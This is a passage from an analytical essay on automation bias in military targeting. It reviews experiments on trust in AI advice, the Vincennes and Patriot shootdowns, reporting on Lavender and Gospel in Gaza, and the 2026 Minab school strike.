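which is more than half whenever *q* is greater than *p*. An operator who is right 70 per cent of the time should therefore side with software that is right 90 per cent of the time, because in a disagreement the software will be right in 79 cases out of 100. If snow cuts the software's accuracy to 60 per cent and the operator still manages 70, the figure falls to 39 in 100, and the same habit of deferring now does harm.

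Holbrook's participants deferred because they misjudged *q*. In the online experiment they rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9. The robot was actually right half the time, so when it disagreed with a laboratory participant, it was right in only 28 per cent of cases. Its disagreeing half the time was a clue that at least one of the two was guessing, since two good judges of the same pictures would agree more often. But the participants were only about 55 per cent confident in their own first answers, and many may have concluded that they were the ones guessing.

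The participants over-trusted the robot, but that is weak evidence of an irrational preference for machines. The experiment had no human adviser for comparison, and the participants could not have discovered from the results that the robot was useless. Holbrook and colleagues also emphasize that the task doesn't resemble real target identification, that it wasn't especially stressful, and that future studies should include people with military or police experience.

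### Soldiers who discount the software

The best-known evidence against automation bias comes from *Black Box Warfare* (Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky, July 2026), which reports two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The researchers built a close replica of a real AI targeting system and asked participants to decide on strikes. Participants were more willing to approve strikes recommended by human intelligence officers than by the software. Shereshevsky adds that the difference was largest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. It disappeared when participants received more detailed information. According to the abstract, which the security writer Schneier reprints in *AI for Military Support* (2026), the added explanations also led to "more thoughtful evaluations" of the software's recommendations.

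This experiment comes closer than any other to the real task and the real people, and it seriously weakens the claim that officers will approve whatever a machine proposes. But it compares two sources of advice and does not show that participants caught the bad advice. If officers are warier of software but can't tell which of its proposals are wrong, they will approve fewer strikes, but the same share will be mistakes. Suppose software proposes 100 targets, of which 20 are wrong, and officers who would have approved 80 on a human's word approve only 60. On average, those 60 will still include 12 wrong targets, or one in five, and the officers will have turned down 32 sound ones.

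The approval rate alone can't show whether the officers trusted the software too much or too little. An officer who approves 60 per cent of proposals is too sceptical if 90 per cent are sound, and too trusting if only 30 per cent are. The lower approval rate for AI than for human colleagues could also mean that officers trusted their colleagues too much. Where more detail closed that gap, it may have helped participants judge the target, or it may only have reassured them, as explanations did in several of the civilian studies.

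Australian researchers found that trainee officers neither deferred to AI-style labels nor resisted them much. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues asked the trainees to act as a gunner covering a patrol and showed them 12 video clips of about 20 seconds each. In the clips, a stranger approached with a weapon, a phone or a camera, and the trainees decided whether to shoot. Some clips had correct labels, some had incorrect ones and some had none. The labels made no significant difference to 54 trainees who watched clear footage, or to another 27 who watched a darker, blurred version.

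Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, offer two explanations. They had told the trainees beforehand that the labels might be wrong, and people tend to prefer what they can see to information from an unfamiliar device. Many trainees also reported that they stopped trusting the labels after spotting the first mistake. Dobos and colleagues conclude that armed forces may have to worry about operators ignoring the software as well as obeying it.

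The camera in the clips had an unusual shape, and many trainees apparently mistook it for a weapon. In the researchers' model for the clear footage, the chance of a correct decision was 94 per cent when the stranger carried a rifle but only 32 per cent when he carried the camera. Human judgement can be brittle too, and ignoring a label that correctly identified the camera could have led to the man's death.

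The blurred round, with 27 participants, is too small to provide strong evidence. In one set of blurred clips, the modelled chance of a correct decision was 87 per cent with a wrong label and 70 per cent with no label. A difference of 17 points would matter a great deal if it were real, but it makes no sense that a wrong label would help people. The researchers couldn't distinguish the difference from chance, and they would have had just as much trouble detecting a harmful effect of the same size. The trainees thought the labels mattered more in blurred footage. After seeing incorrect labels, 45 per cent said the labels had made their decision worse in blurred footage, compared with 34 per cent in clear footage.

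*Robots in the moral loop*, a field study, compares how participants in a military setting received ethical advice from a robot and from a human. Several questioned whether a computer could understand right and wrong, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." No participant mentioned following the robot blindly, though people who do so may not notice it or want to admit it.

Attitudes are an unreliable guide to behaviour. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) studies what shapes US servicemembers' trust in AI for strategic decisions, but not how they would respond if it recommended a wrong target. The West Point cadets changed their answers about as often when the advice came from the algorithm as when it came from the human analyst, yet when questioned afterwards they were more likely to disagree than agree that AI is more accurate than people.

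### Why the results differ

| Experiment | Could participants check the advice? | What the researchers compared |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz and Kahn | Partly, within seconds | How often people changed their answer |
| Kahn and colleagues | Yes, in the rounds they analysed | Switches to wrong advice and failures to switch to right advice |
| Holbrook and colleagues | No, the symbol had gone | Reversals after random disagreement |
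| *Black Box Warfare* | Only from the information on the screen | Strikes approved on AI and on human advice |
| Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues | Yes, by watching the footage | Correct decisions with right, wrong and no labels |

Much of the conflict between these findings arises because the teams measured different things, and both findings can be true of the same person. Shereshevsky reports no automation bias, meaning that participants did not favour the machine over a human. Holbrook reports "overtrust", meaning that participants followed a useless machine, though they might well have followed a useless human too.

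The rest of the difference probably depends on how sure people were of their own answer. Holbrook's participants who kept their answer after a disagreement had started out about 66 per cent confident, and those who changed it about 49 per cent. In the aircraft survey, people who got every practice round wrong switched more than 25 per cent of the time on AI advice, compared with 18 per cent for those with perfect scores. Switching also rose by about three and a half percentage points in the harder rounds, but those rounds combined hidden features with time pressure, so the rise can't be attributed to either alone. The Australian trainees were sure of what they saw and ignored the labels. They reported higher confidence when the footage was blurred, so confidence doesn't always match how well a person can see.

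If uncertainty makes people defer, snow and camouflage are doubly dangerous, because they lower the software's accuracy and also make the analyst less sure of her own eyes and readier to accept a label. An officer who works from a summary of fused reports is in much the same position as Holbrook's participants, who could no longer see the symbol. Higher stakes have the opposite effect. In both of Holbrook's experiments, participants who had first seen civilians were less likely to reverse themselves than those who had first seen enemies, and the Israeli participants were most sceptical of the software when many bystanders might die. Over-trust may therefore be greatest in routine identifications early in the targeting cycle, which nobody experiences as a decision to kill. A wrong label may then stay in the file for days before an officer hesitates over the strike.

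All of these experiments also presented each case to the participant and asked for an answer, so none could measure errors of omission. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own design. The experiments were also too short to show the slow loss of vigilance behind the accuracy paradox, which develops as people get used to a system. The cadets took a median of 12 minutes, and the Australian sessions lasted about 20.

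### What training seems to change

The gap between the cadets and the civilians is the best evidence that training reduces over-trust, but several other things could explain it. The civilians answered in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time many people had learned from chatbots that AI can sound confident when it is wrong. The civilians came from nine countries and were 57 per cent women, while the cadets attended a selective American academy and were 28 per cent women. Fewer than half of the cadets the course director emailed completed the survey. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77 per cent correct in the practice rounds against the civilians' 52 per cent.

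The cadets still made fewer errors after the regression controlled for some of these differences. But the regression also gives reason to doubt that knowledge of AI helped them, because it showed no significant relationship between participants' knowledge of AI and their errors. Familiarity with making decisions under pressure may matter more than courses on AI, or West Point may admit careful people. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their study can't determine the cause.

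Simple warnings have unpredictable effects. After hearing that labels could be wrong, the Australian trainees discounted the correct ones too. People deferred to Holbrook's robot even though it introduced itself as fallible. A general reminder that AI makes mistakes gives no information about which outputs to doubt, so people apply it according to temperament. Showing trainees real failures should be more useful, but if they see only failures, they may dismiss the system altogether, as many of the Australians did. They would also need to see where it succeeds, with enough examples of each to learn to recognize difficult conditions.

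Another approach is to change the procedure so that people must think before relying on the machine. Holbrook and colleagues suggest such *cognitive forcing*, for example by requiring a period of deliberation or showing the advice only on request. They cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which these measures reduced over-trust. But their own results suggest a limit, because every participant had taken as much time as they wanted and committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still deferred to it. Writing down a judgement first lets operators see that they disagree with the machine, but doesn't help them if they have no way to resolve the disagreement.

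Training also can't do much about over-trust if the orders themselves require it. Kahn and colleagues point out that a standard procedure might require personnel to rely on an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants. The fault then lies with whoever wrote the procedure, and the operator who obeys it isn't biased.

### An exercise that could settle it

The missing experiment would have to last long enough for crews to get used to the software. An army could run it during a month-long exercise with, say, 40 trained crews. Ten would work without the software, and the other 30 would each handle about 100 of its recommendations a day. Half of those 30 would have trained beforehand on examples of the software's failures and successes. For the first two weeks the software would be right 98 per cent of the time. Then, without telling anyone, the umpires would introduce new camouflage and decoys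 that cut its accuracy to 70 per cent. Throughout the exercise, they would also make sure the imagery included launchers that the software fails to flag.

The umpires, who know what every vehicle is, would record how often each crew accepted correct advice, how often it accepted wrong advice, how many unflagged launchers it found, and how long it spent on checks. A second group of crews could receive the same recommendations but be told they came from a human intelligence cell, to separate distrust of machines from general caution about strikes.

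If crews kept accepting wrong advice at the old rate for days after the camouflage appeared, over-trust would be a real military problem as well as a laboratory one. If they found fewer of the unflagged launchers than crews without the software did, the alerts would be narrowing their attention, whatever their attitude to AI. But if they began rejecting more of the wrong advice within hours and accepted right advice as often as before, critics would have to give up the claim that human review adds little. If they accepted less of both, that would show they had noticed something was wrong but could not tell which targets it affected. They would then need another sensor or more time, because more suspicion would not help.

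## Wartime cases from air defence and Gaza

Until an army runs such an exercise, the best evidence about trained crews comes from wartime failures. Investigators have reconstructed two air-defence cases in detail, those of the USS Vincennes in 1988 and the Patriot batteries in Iraq in 2003. The software in both followed fixed rules rather than learning from data, but its users still had to decide how far to trust what it displayed. In Gaza, Israel has used newer software that scores people and buildings, and most of the evidence about it is anonymous testimony.

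Accident inquiries can establish what the crew saw and whether misplaced trust was the problem, but not how often people trust a system too much, because nobody opens an inquiry when a crew rightly accepts or rightly ignores a warning.

### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and displayed their position, speed and altitude. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, compared the system's recordings with the crew's testimony.

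According to the recordings, the aircraft climbed steadily and Aegis never received a military identification code from it, but the crew believed it was an Iranian F-14 fighter diving towards them. The crew got the F-14 identification from a separate device that reads the codes aircraft transmit. The identification supervisor aimed this device at the airport as the airliner took off and left it there for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on. The device picked up a code that Iranian F-14s used, probably from a military aircraft on the ground, and the supervisor announced an F-14. In the last half-minute before the captain fired, another operator repeatedly called out that the aircraft was descending.

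| Distance from the ship | Altitude recorded by Aegis | Altitude an operator later recalled |
|---|---|---|
| 25 nautical miles | 8,400 feet | 12,000 feet |
| 22 nautical miles | 9,200 feet | 10,300 feet |
| 15 nautical miles | 11,000 feet | 7,700 feet |
| 10 nautical miles | 12,950 feet | 7,800 feet |

Some of these memories may be of the wrong moment. The inquiry concluded that one crew member's figure came from when the airliner passed through 7,800 feet as it fell. But the calls of "descending" came before the ship fired its missiles, so faulty memory can't explain them.

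Nobody has settled why the crew wrongly believed the airliner was descending. The inquiry's medical experts suggested "scenario fulfilment", in which a person who is sure of an attack unconsciously distorts the data to fit it. The inquiry also thought the operator might have called out the falling distance and others took it for an altitude. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, describes a third possibility, later reconstructed by the naval officer Kristen Dotterway. Aegis had replaced the airliner's track number with one from another ship, and the old number soon belonged to a US Navy aircraft landing on a distant carrier. An operator who asked for the old number would have got the altitude of that descending aircraft.

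The inquiry's only reason for ruling out a mix-up of tracks was that no second aircraft had shared the airliner's new number. But its own timeline shows that an operator called up the old number for five seconds, a minute or two before the captain fired. By then another aircraft held that number and was flying at 448 knots. The crew reported the airliner's speed as 445 knots, when it was about 380. The similarity could be a coincidence, but it fits Dotterway's account well.

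The air-defence adviser on the Vincennes had the correct altitude on the console directly in front of him, but didn't look at it before passing on a claim that the aircraft was descending. The captain was watching the gunboats, and the large screens in front of him couldn't show altitude. Some authors cite the case as one of people rejecting correct advice from a machine, but to reject it, the crew would have had to know what Aegis showed and prefer their own view. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, noted in his endorsement of the investigation report that Aegis was never supposed to identify types of aircraft. It supplied numbers, and a standing order required operators to label any track from Iran "assumed enemy".

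The adviser told investigators that "data to me doesn't mean anything, because I reacted to people" he knew to be reliable. His mistake was to trust colleagues without checking the readings, which is different from looking at the readings and rejecting them. His statement is still the best support in the record for the view that the crew gave the machine's data too little weight. But the F-14 label itself began with too much trust in a device, since it rested on a code that appeared only once.

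Not everyone was convinced. One officer on the Vincennes jumped up and said "possible COMAIR", meaning a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge it. On the USS Sides, about 18 miles away, two crew members took the aircraft for a pilgrim flight. The captain of the Sides also judged it no threat, though partly because it wasn't heading for his ship.

Senior officers disagreed about whether better information would have saved the airliner. In the inquiry's opinion, the captain might not have fired if he had relied on Aegis data alone. General George Crist, the head of US Central Command, thought the report of a descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted it, because he thought an unidentified aircraft that had left a military airfield, was flying straight at the ship and ignored its warnings would have looked hostile even while climbing. If Crowe was right, only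 a different rule for unidentified aircraft, or more time, could have prevented the attack.

The captain's conduct gives Crist's view some support. He had permission to fire at 20 miles but held off because he had detected none of the radar signals an attacking fighter might emit. He was apparently still weighing the evidence, so a correct altitude might have mattered. If so, a modest change would have been enough, such as a rule that a second person confirm any report that could trigger a launch, or an on-screen mark showing that an aircraft was climbing. Ding reports that Matt Jaffe, an engineer on the project in the 1970s, had argued for such an indicator until he was screaming at his boss. Without one, operators had to compare successive altitude readings in their heads or on scratch pads. After the shootdown, Crowe recommended looking into such a display.

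In the inquiry, the US military investigated its own officers and found no negligence. Ding counts more than 70 references to the captain in the report and none to RCA, the company that built Aegis.

### Patriot batteries, 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system that sorts radar tracks into aircraft, ballistic missiles and anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. In its semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator authorizes it. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator intervenes, which makes it close to an autonomous weapon. However, the first of the two fatal shootdowns in the 2003 invasion of Iraq happened because people believed the label the system gave a track and acted on it.

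Shortly before three in the morning on 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the Patriot crew saw the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They queried the track electronically and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen.

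The label was wrong because the Army had programmed Patriot with very broad criteria, based on anti-radiation missiles worldwide instead of the ones Iraq was known to have. A descending Tornado that didn't identify itself fit those criteria. The aircraft's transponder had failed, probably through a loss of power that produced no warning in the cockpit. All coalition aircraft also used a second, simpler code, but the battery hadn't loaded it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew had only a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and couldn't see the wider air picture.

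The British board found that if the crew had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the track as the Tornado changed course. But the Army had trained the crew to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Their exercises covered generic threats but not how to recognize a false alarm. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command's investigation concluded that the crew had followed existing procedures and rules of engagement.

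The second shootdown, less than two weeks later, killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Hawley (2017), a psychologist at the Army's research laboratory who has worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, describes it in *Patriot Wars*. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders kept the launchers on standby so that someone could take a second look before the automatic mode fired. Then the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, which engineers later attributed to radar interference. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered the launchers to "ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries below were in automatic mode, a launcher fired at once. The interceptor found no missile and homed in on the F/A-18.

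Central Command's investigation instead found that two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post (2004). The two accounts may be compatible. Ding explains that when Patriot radars close together tracked the same aircraft, their pulses could create a false missile track. If that happened here, the agreement of the three posts was weak evidence of a missile, because all three were repeating the same error.

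Hawley counts two friendly aircraft among 11 Patriot engagements, or 18 per cent. Ding counts three incidents in 12 engagements, or 25 per cent, by including one in which a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16 and the F-16's pilot destroyed the battery. The battery did not fire in that incident, so 18 per cent is the better measure of how often Patriot crews fired on friendly aircraft.

Hawley traces the crews' trust back to the 1991 Gulf War, when the Army used the automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles and was delighted with it. Despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army then cut its crews' experience and training. The remaining training was largely rote drills, which Hawley argues make operators brittle in the same sense as software. In his view, a highly automated system with an inadequately trained crew is in practice fully automated.

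This was over-trust because operational tests had already shown that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles. The Army neither fixed the problem nor taught crews about it. Operators trusted the system because their instructors had taught them to. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer who had ordered the launchers to ready, because it believed he should have stopped the engagement. Hawley thought this was unfair, since the crews had done what they were trained to do.

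Ding doubts that better training would have helped much, because even an experienced crew would have had very little time or information to overrule the classification. The board's finding about waiting suggests that training could have helped, since a crew that had practised on false alarms might have held fire for a few more seconds. With a real missile, though, that delay could have killed them. Both authors agree that a deeper cause was that the Army and its contractor settled Patriot's design early and let soldiers try it only when it was too late to change much.

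The British inquiry lists eight contributory factors in the loss of the Tornado and doesn't rank them. Any one of several changes would probably have prevented the loss, including narrower criteria in the software, a working transponder, or a rule against firing on an unconfirmed track. Better crew training would have been less certain to prevent it.

After a Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force's first response was to withdraw the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for a crew to ask permission, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq had no more missiles to fire at it. Hawley warns that operators who supervise the system too closely could be overwhelmed in a mass attack, a failure caused by too little trust rather than too much.

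SpaceNews reported that the Defense Science Board, a panel of Pentagon advisers, had concluded that Patriot had too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a larger role in choosing targets. The Army now teaches trainees to question the system's classifications. In 2010, the Pentagon's operational test office, DOT&E, still found that Patriot's complexity exceeded its operators' capabilities and training. In 2017, Hawley wrote that mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, especially when events did not follow the script.

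A similar misidentification occurred in December 2024, when the crew of the cruiser USS Gettysburg mistook an American F/A-18 for a Houthi cruise missile and shot it down, according to the Navy investigation described in TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

### Why the two cases seem to point in opposite directions

With hindsight, the crew of the Vincennes should have believed its display. But if a navy responded by training its crews to trust their systems more, they would be more likely to repeat the mistake of the Patriot crew, which believed its display when it should have doubted it.

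In each case, people acted on a claim that nobody had checked against a second source. On the Vincennes, the second source was in plain view, so confirming the altitude would have taken only a few seconds if a rule had required it. The Patriot crew did try to check, but the transponder was dead and the radio link was poor. The same rule would have helped them only if the Army had also given them a second source they could use.

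Both crews also took silence as a sign of hostility. The airliner didn't answer the ship's warnings, probably because its pilot was busy with air traffic control and wasn't listening to the distress frequency. The Tornado didn't answer because its transponder was broken. Any friendly or civilian aircraft with a busy pilot or a failed power supply would be as silent as an enemy. Silence is therefore weaker evidence of hostility where such aircraft are common, and over Kuwait in March 2003 they were far more common than Iraqi anti-radiation missiles.

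### Lavender and Gospel in Gaza

The Israeli military has not published the records needed to reconstruct its use of Lavender and Gospel the way Fogarty reconstructed the Vincennes shootdown. The best-known account of Lavender is by the journalist Yuval Abraham, published in April 2024 in +972 Magazine and its Hebrew partner, Local Call. It is based on interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who said they had worked with such systems during the war.

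By the officers' account, Lavender gave people in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to belong to the armed wing of Hamas or Islamic Jihad. Early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Intelligence staff checked a sample of several hundred by hand and found that about 90 per cent were correctly identified. After this check, about two weeks into the war, commanders allowed officers to adopt its lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. The officers said they spent about 20 seconds on a target, mainly to make sure it was a man.

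The Israeli military denied this, saying it used no artificial intelligence system to identify militants or predict whether a person was one. It described the software as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said its output was not a list of people the military could attack. Under its directives, analysts had to examine each target independently and verify that it met the definitions in international law and the military's own restrictions.

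The two accounts conflict less on procedure than they seem to, because a directive can require an independent examination that hurried officers don't carry out. They do conflict on what the software does, and a recording of a 2023 talk, which The Guardian reported on in April 2024, counts against the denial. In it, a senior officer of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, described using machine learning in the 2021 fighting to find unknown Hamas members by their resemblance to known ones. He also said that people made the decisions. The figures of 37,000, 10 per cent and 20 seconds still depend on the anonymous officers. They had first-hand knowledge, but six people can't show how typical a 20-second check was across the force.

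If the officers are right, over-trust is only part of the explanation. The Patriot crew fired because they believed the label. The Israeli commanders, on this account, weren't overestimating the system, because they had measured its error rate and accepted one wrong name in ten.

The commanders may still have relied too much on the 90 per cent figure. The officers said that the people who trained Lavender used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included some civil defence workers. If those who checked the sample used an equally loose definition, they would have counted some civilians as correct identifications. The sample also dated from the start of the war, before most of the population had fled their homes. The officers also described Lavender wrongly flagging people who shared a militant's name or used a phone that had once belonged to one.

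Accuracy also depended on the cutoff score commanders chose. One officer said that the number of operatives kept changing with the army's cutoff, and that a broader definition brought in police and civil defence staff. In a hypothetical case, 10,000 people score above a high cutoff and 9,000 of them are militants. If commanders then lower the cutoff to take in another 10,000 people, only half of whom are militants, the list's accuracy falls from 90 to 70 per cent without any change to the model.

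Commanders also set limits on how many civilians a strike could kill. Abraham's sources said that the army allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and sometimes more than 100 for a senior commander. The New York Times reported in December 2024 that an order issued on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in a strike. It found that officers in earlier wars had rarely been allowed to risk ten. The newspaper drew on military records and interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, many of them unnamed, so its evidence is stronger than Abraham's on this point. The military acknowledged that its rules had changed after the Hamas attack, but said it had always acted lawfully.

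A better model would have spared some of the people whom Lavender marked wrongly. If the 10 per cent error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were wrongly marked, though not everyone on the list was attacked. A better model would not have protected the family of a correctly identified militant whom the air force bombed at home. A better-trained analyst could have caught a shared name or a second-hand phone, but only with time to read the file. The Israeli personnel in *Black Box Warfare* were warier of software than of human colleagues, but such wariness is of little use when the procedure requires only a check that the target is male. A lower limit on civilian deaths would have prevented some strikes regardless of how the army had found the target.

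The case for blaming the rule is even stronger for Gospel, which recommends buildings as targets. In November 2023 Abraham quoted anonymous intelligence sources who said that the file on each target in a home gave the number of civilians likely to die there. If so, the officers who approved those strikes had an estimate of the deaths and decided to accept that number.

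## The strike on the school in Minab

The US officers who approved a strike in the southern Iranian town of Minab on 28 February 2026 apparently didn't know there were civilians in the building, unlike the Israeli officers in Abraham's account of Gospel. Their records listed it as a military site, although it had become a primary school years before. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, so the public account comes largely from officials who spoke anonymously to journalists.

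### How the school stayed on the target list

The Shajareh Tayyebeh school stood beside a Revolutionary Guard navy base, in a building that had once belonged to the base. Using satellite images, The New York Times (2026) found that a fence separating the two went up between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near the building came down, and three public entrances opened. Someone painted a sports field on the asphalt and coloured the walls blue and pink.

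The building's label did not change. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) keeps the US military's database of potential targets, each with what Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* calls a "basic encyclopedia" entry. Press accounts differ on how this building was listed. Newser, summarizing several of them, says it was listed as a factory, while Bloomberg's sources described a Revolutionary Guard facility. Either way, it was listed as a military target. The DIA had long given China, North Korea and Iran's missiles priority over Iran's navy, so its analysts probably had little reason to revisit the entry.

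In 2019 one analyst noticed that the site had changed, and recorded this in a digital tool that was not linked to the official target database. The DIA later passed the old label to Central Command, where officers used it to create the coordinates for the strike.

Several checks could still have caught the mistake. When DIA data are old, intelligence officers are supposed to verify them against imagery or data from NGA. Reviewers should also look at each target again in the last day or two before a strike, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026). The Pentagon also keeps no-strike lists of schools, hospitals and places of worship. Wes Bryant, who worked in the Pentagon's civilian protection office, told the Associated Press that staff knew the list was out of date and that cuts to the office had stopped the work of updating it (*As the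 Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*).

The imagery behind the strike may have been recent enough to show a school. The New York Times reported that it was seven years old, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. That would date it to about 2019, after the fence had gone up. CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of Bloomberg's reporting, adds that bright walls and a football pitch were already visible in commercial images from 2018. If these dates are right, either nobody looked at the imagery closely or someone did and trusted the label more.

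### The strike and the death tolls

Bombs began falling on Tehran at about 9.40 that morning, and the school's staff started telephoning parents to collect their children. The provincial governor said the strike happened at around 10.45, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). But a teacher who survived said the first missile hit the school steps at about 11.16 and the second hit the building less than a minute later, according to Airwars (2026), a London group that investigates civilian deaths. A Red Crescent doctor said that staff had moved some pupils into the prayer room after the first explosion, and that the second missile hit that area.

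Early death tolls came from Iranian officials. Ali and Stewart (2026) reported on 11 March, in *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*, that Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva had said the strike killed 150 students. The New York Times gave the Iranian figure as at least 175 people the same day. Iranian authorities most often gave a total of 168. Amnesty International's *Amnesty's research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026) reports this total alongside an inconsistent official breakdown, which lists "at least 110" schoolchildren but counts 66 boys and 54 girls, or 120 in all.

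On 9 April the local prosecutor lowered the total to 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Airwars examined names, ages and family ties. As of its 8 October update, it counts at least 157 dead, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and at most 168. A UN fact-finding mission also reported 157 dead, including 123 children. These figures are the best supported because Airwars identified everyone in its minimum count by name.

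### Explanations from March to September

President Trump at first blamed Iran. On 11 March The New York Times reported that the military's preliminary inquiry had found the United States responsible, and that officers had relied on outdated DIA data. Investigators had considered whether an AI model or another data program was to blame. Officials told the newspaper that new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake and that a common human error was more likely. They also said that Claude, then still part of Maven, did not directly create targets.

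A week later Albergotti argued in more detail that people were to blame. The site was a *deliberate target*, which staff choose in advance, and it had probably come from a list that Central Command had built up over decades. Analysts had missed changes in the imagery, as well as public information about the school, which Reuters found even in Iranian business listings. Albergotti argued that AI would have been less likely to make this mistake because it can search far more material than human staff can.

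In June the Los Angeles Times reported the analyst's note of 2019, which showed that someone in US intelligence had known about the school for almost seven years. The earlier explanation, "outdated data", had suggested that the military didn't know. According to The Decoder's summary, at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the authoritative one. That database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on people typing in changes. Its automated replacement, MARS, is years behind schedule, and congressional auditors had pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Staff had reviewed the Minab building several times without updating its entry.

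The problem predated the war with Iran. In Syria in the mid-2010s, some target data were 10 or 20 years old. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 there was hardly anyone to fill the posts. He also said a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence.

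Bloomberg reported on the unpublished inquiry on 19 September. Its sources, who had taken part in the internal review, agreed that the data were out of date but said some Central Command staff had also trusted Maven too much. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports, from the same sources, that Maven had recommended the site for attack on the first day. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier wars took minutes. Some staff had also expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence by itself, according to *Удар США по школе в Иране* (Kalinin, 2026), a Ukrainian news report on the Bloomberg investigation.

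Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike. The newsletter article *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) quotes the reply, though its headline goes further than the reporting it summarizes. Bloomberg's sources listed reliance on AI as one of several causes, alongside the flawed intelligence and staff cuts.

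### What the inquiries have established

No US official release has confirmed or corrected any of this. The closest to an acknowledgement came on 19 May, when Admiral Cooper said the strike "correlated" with a US attack. Weeks later, Trump still told reporters, "I don't think it was us." The Associated Press reported that by early July investigators had finished much of their work and Central Command was reviewing the findings. Later that month CNN reported that the military had delayed a related review of the intelligence, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*.

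Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October Bloomberg reported that senior Pentagon officials planned to wait until after the midterm elections on 3 November to release them, as did Common Dreams (2026, *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids*). The findings were still unpublished on 26 November, according to O'Connor (2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*). By comparison, the Pentagon accepted responsibility for the Kabul strike of August 2021 and gave details within a month.

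The UN mission published its own report in September. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that the mission wrote to Washington three times without a reply, so it had no access to US targeting records. The mission concluded that the United States had aimed at the school building, and rejected the explanation that a missile meant for the base had hit it by accident. It found reasonable grounds to believe that the attack was a war crime. News accounts differ on which crime. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes "launching an indiscriminate attack", while EconoTimes quotes "making a civilian object the object of an attack".

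The mission's conclusion is compatible with the account of stale data, because a force can aim at a building on purpose and be wrong about what it is, which is what the leaks describe. The missiles went where officers had sent them, so more accurate missiles would not have spared the school. Whether the officers should have known what the building was is a separate question, on which Amnesty International concluded in March that the United States had failed to take all feasible precautions.

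### When no warning looks like a check

The wrong label at Minab came from a database. Nobody has reported that a model mislabeled an image there, as happened in most of the target recognition failures described earlier. Even a perfect vision model would have made no difference if the staff used it only to search for launchers elsewhere.

If Bloomberg's sources are right, the staff instead made an error of omission. Usually that means a crew overlooks a launcher that the system hasn't flagged. Here the target was on the screen, and the staff missed a reason to remove it. They took the absence of a warning as evidence that the record was sound.

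The absence of a warning is good evidence only if the software would probably have given one. Let *s* be the share of entries on a target list that are out of date, and *w* the chance that the software flags such an entry. If it never raises a false alarm, the share of unflagged entries that are out of date is

*s*(1 − *w*) / (1 − *sw*)

Suppose 20 of 1,000 entries are out of date. Software that catches 80 per cent of these would flag 16 and leave 4 among the other 984, or 0.4 per cent. If the software has no such function, *w* is zero and the share of unflagged entries that are out of date is *s*, or 2 per cent. Unflagged entries look the same on the screen in both cases. An officer who wrongly assumes that the function exists will think the share of outdated entries is about a fifth of what it is.

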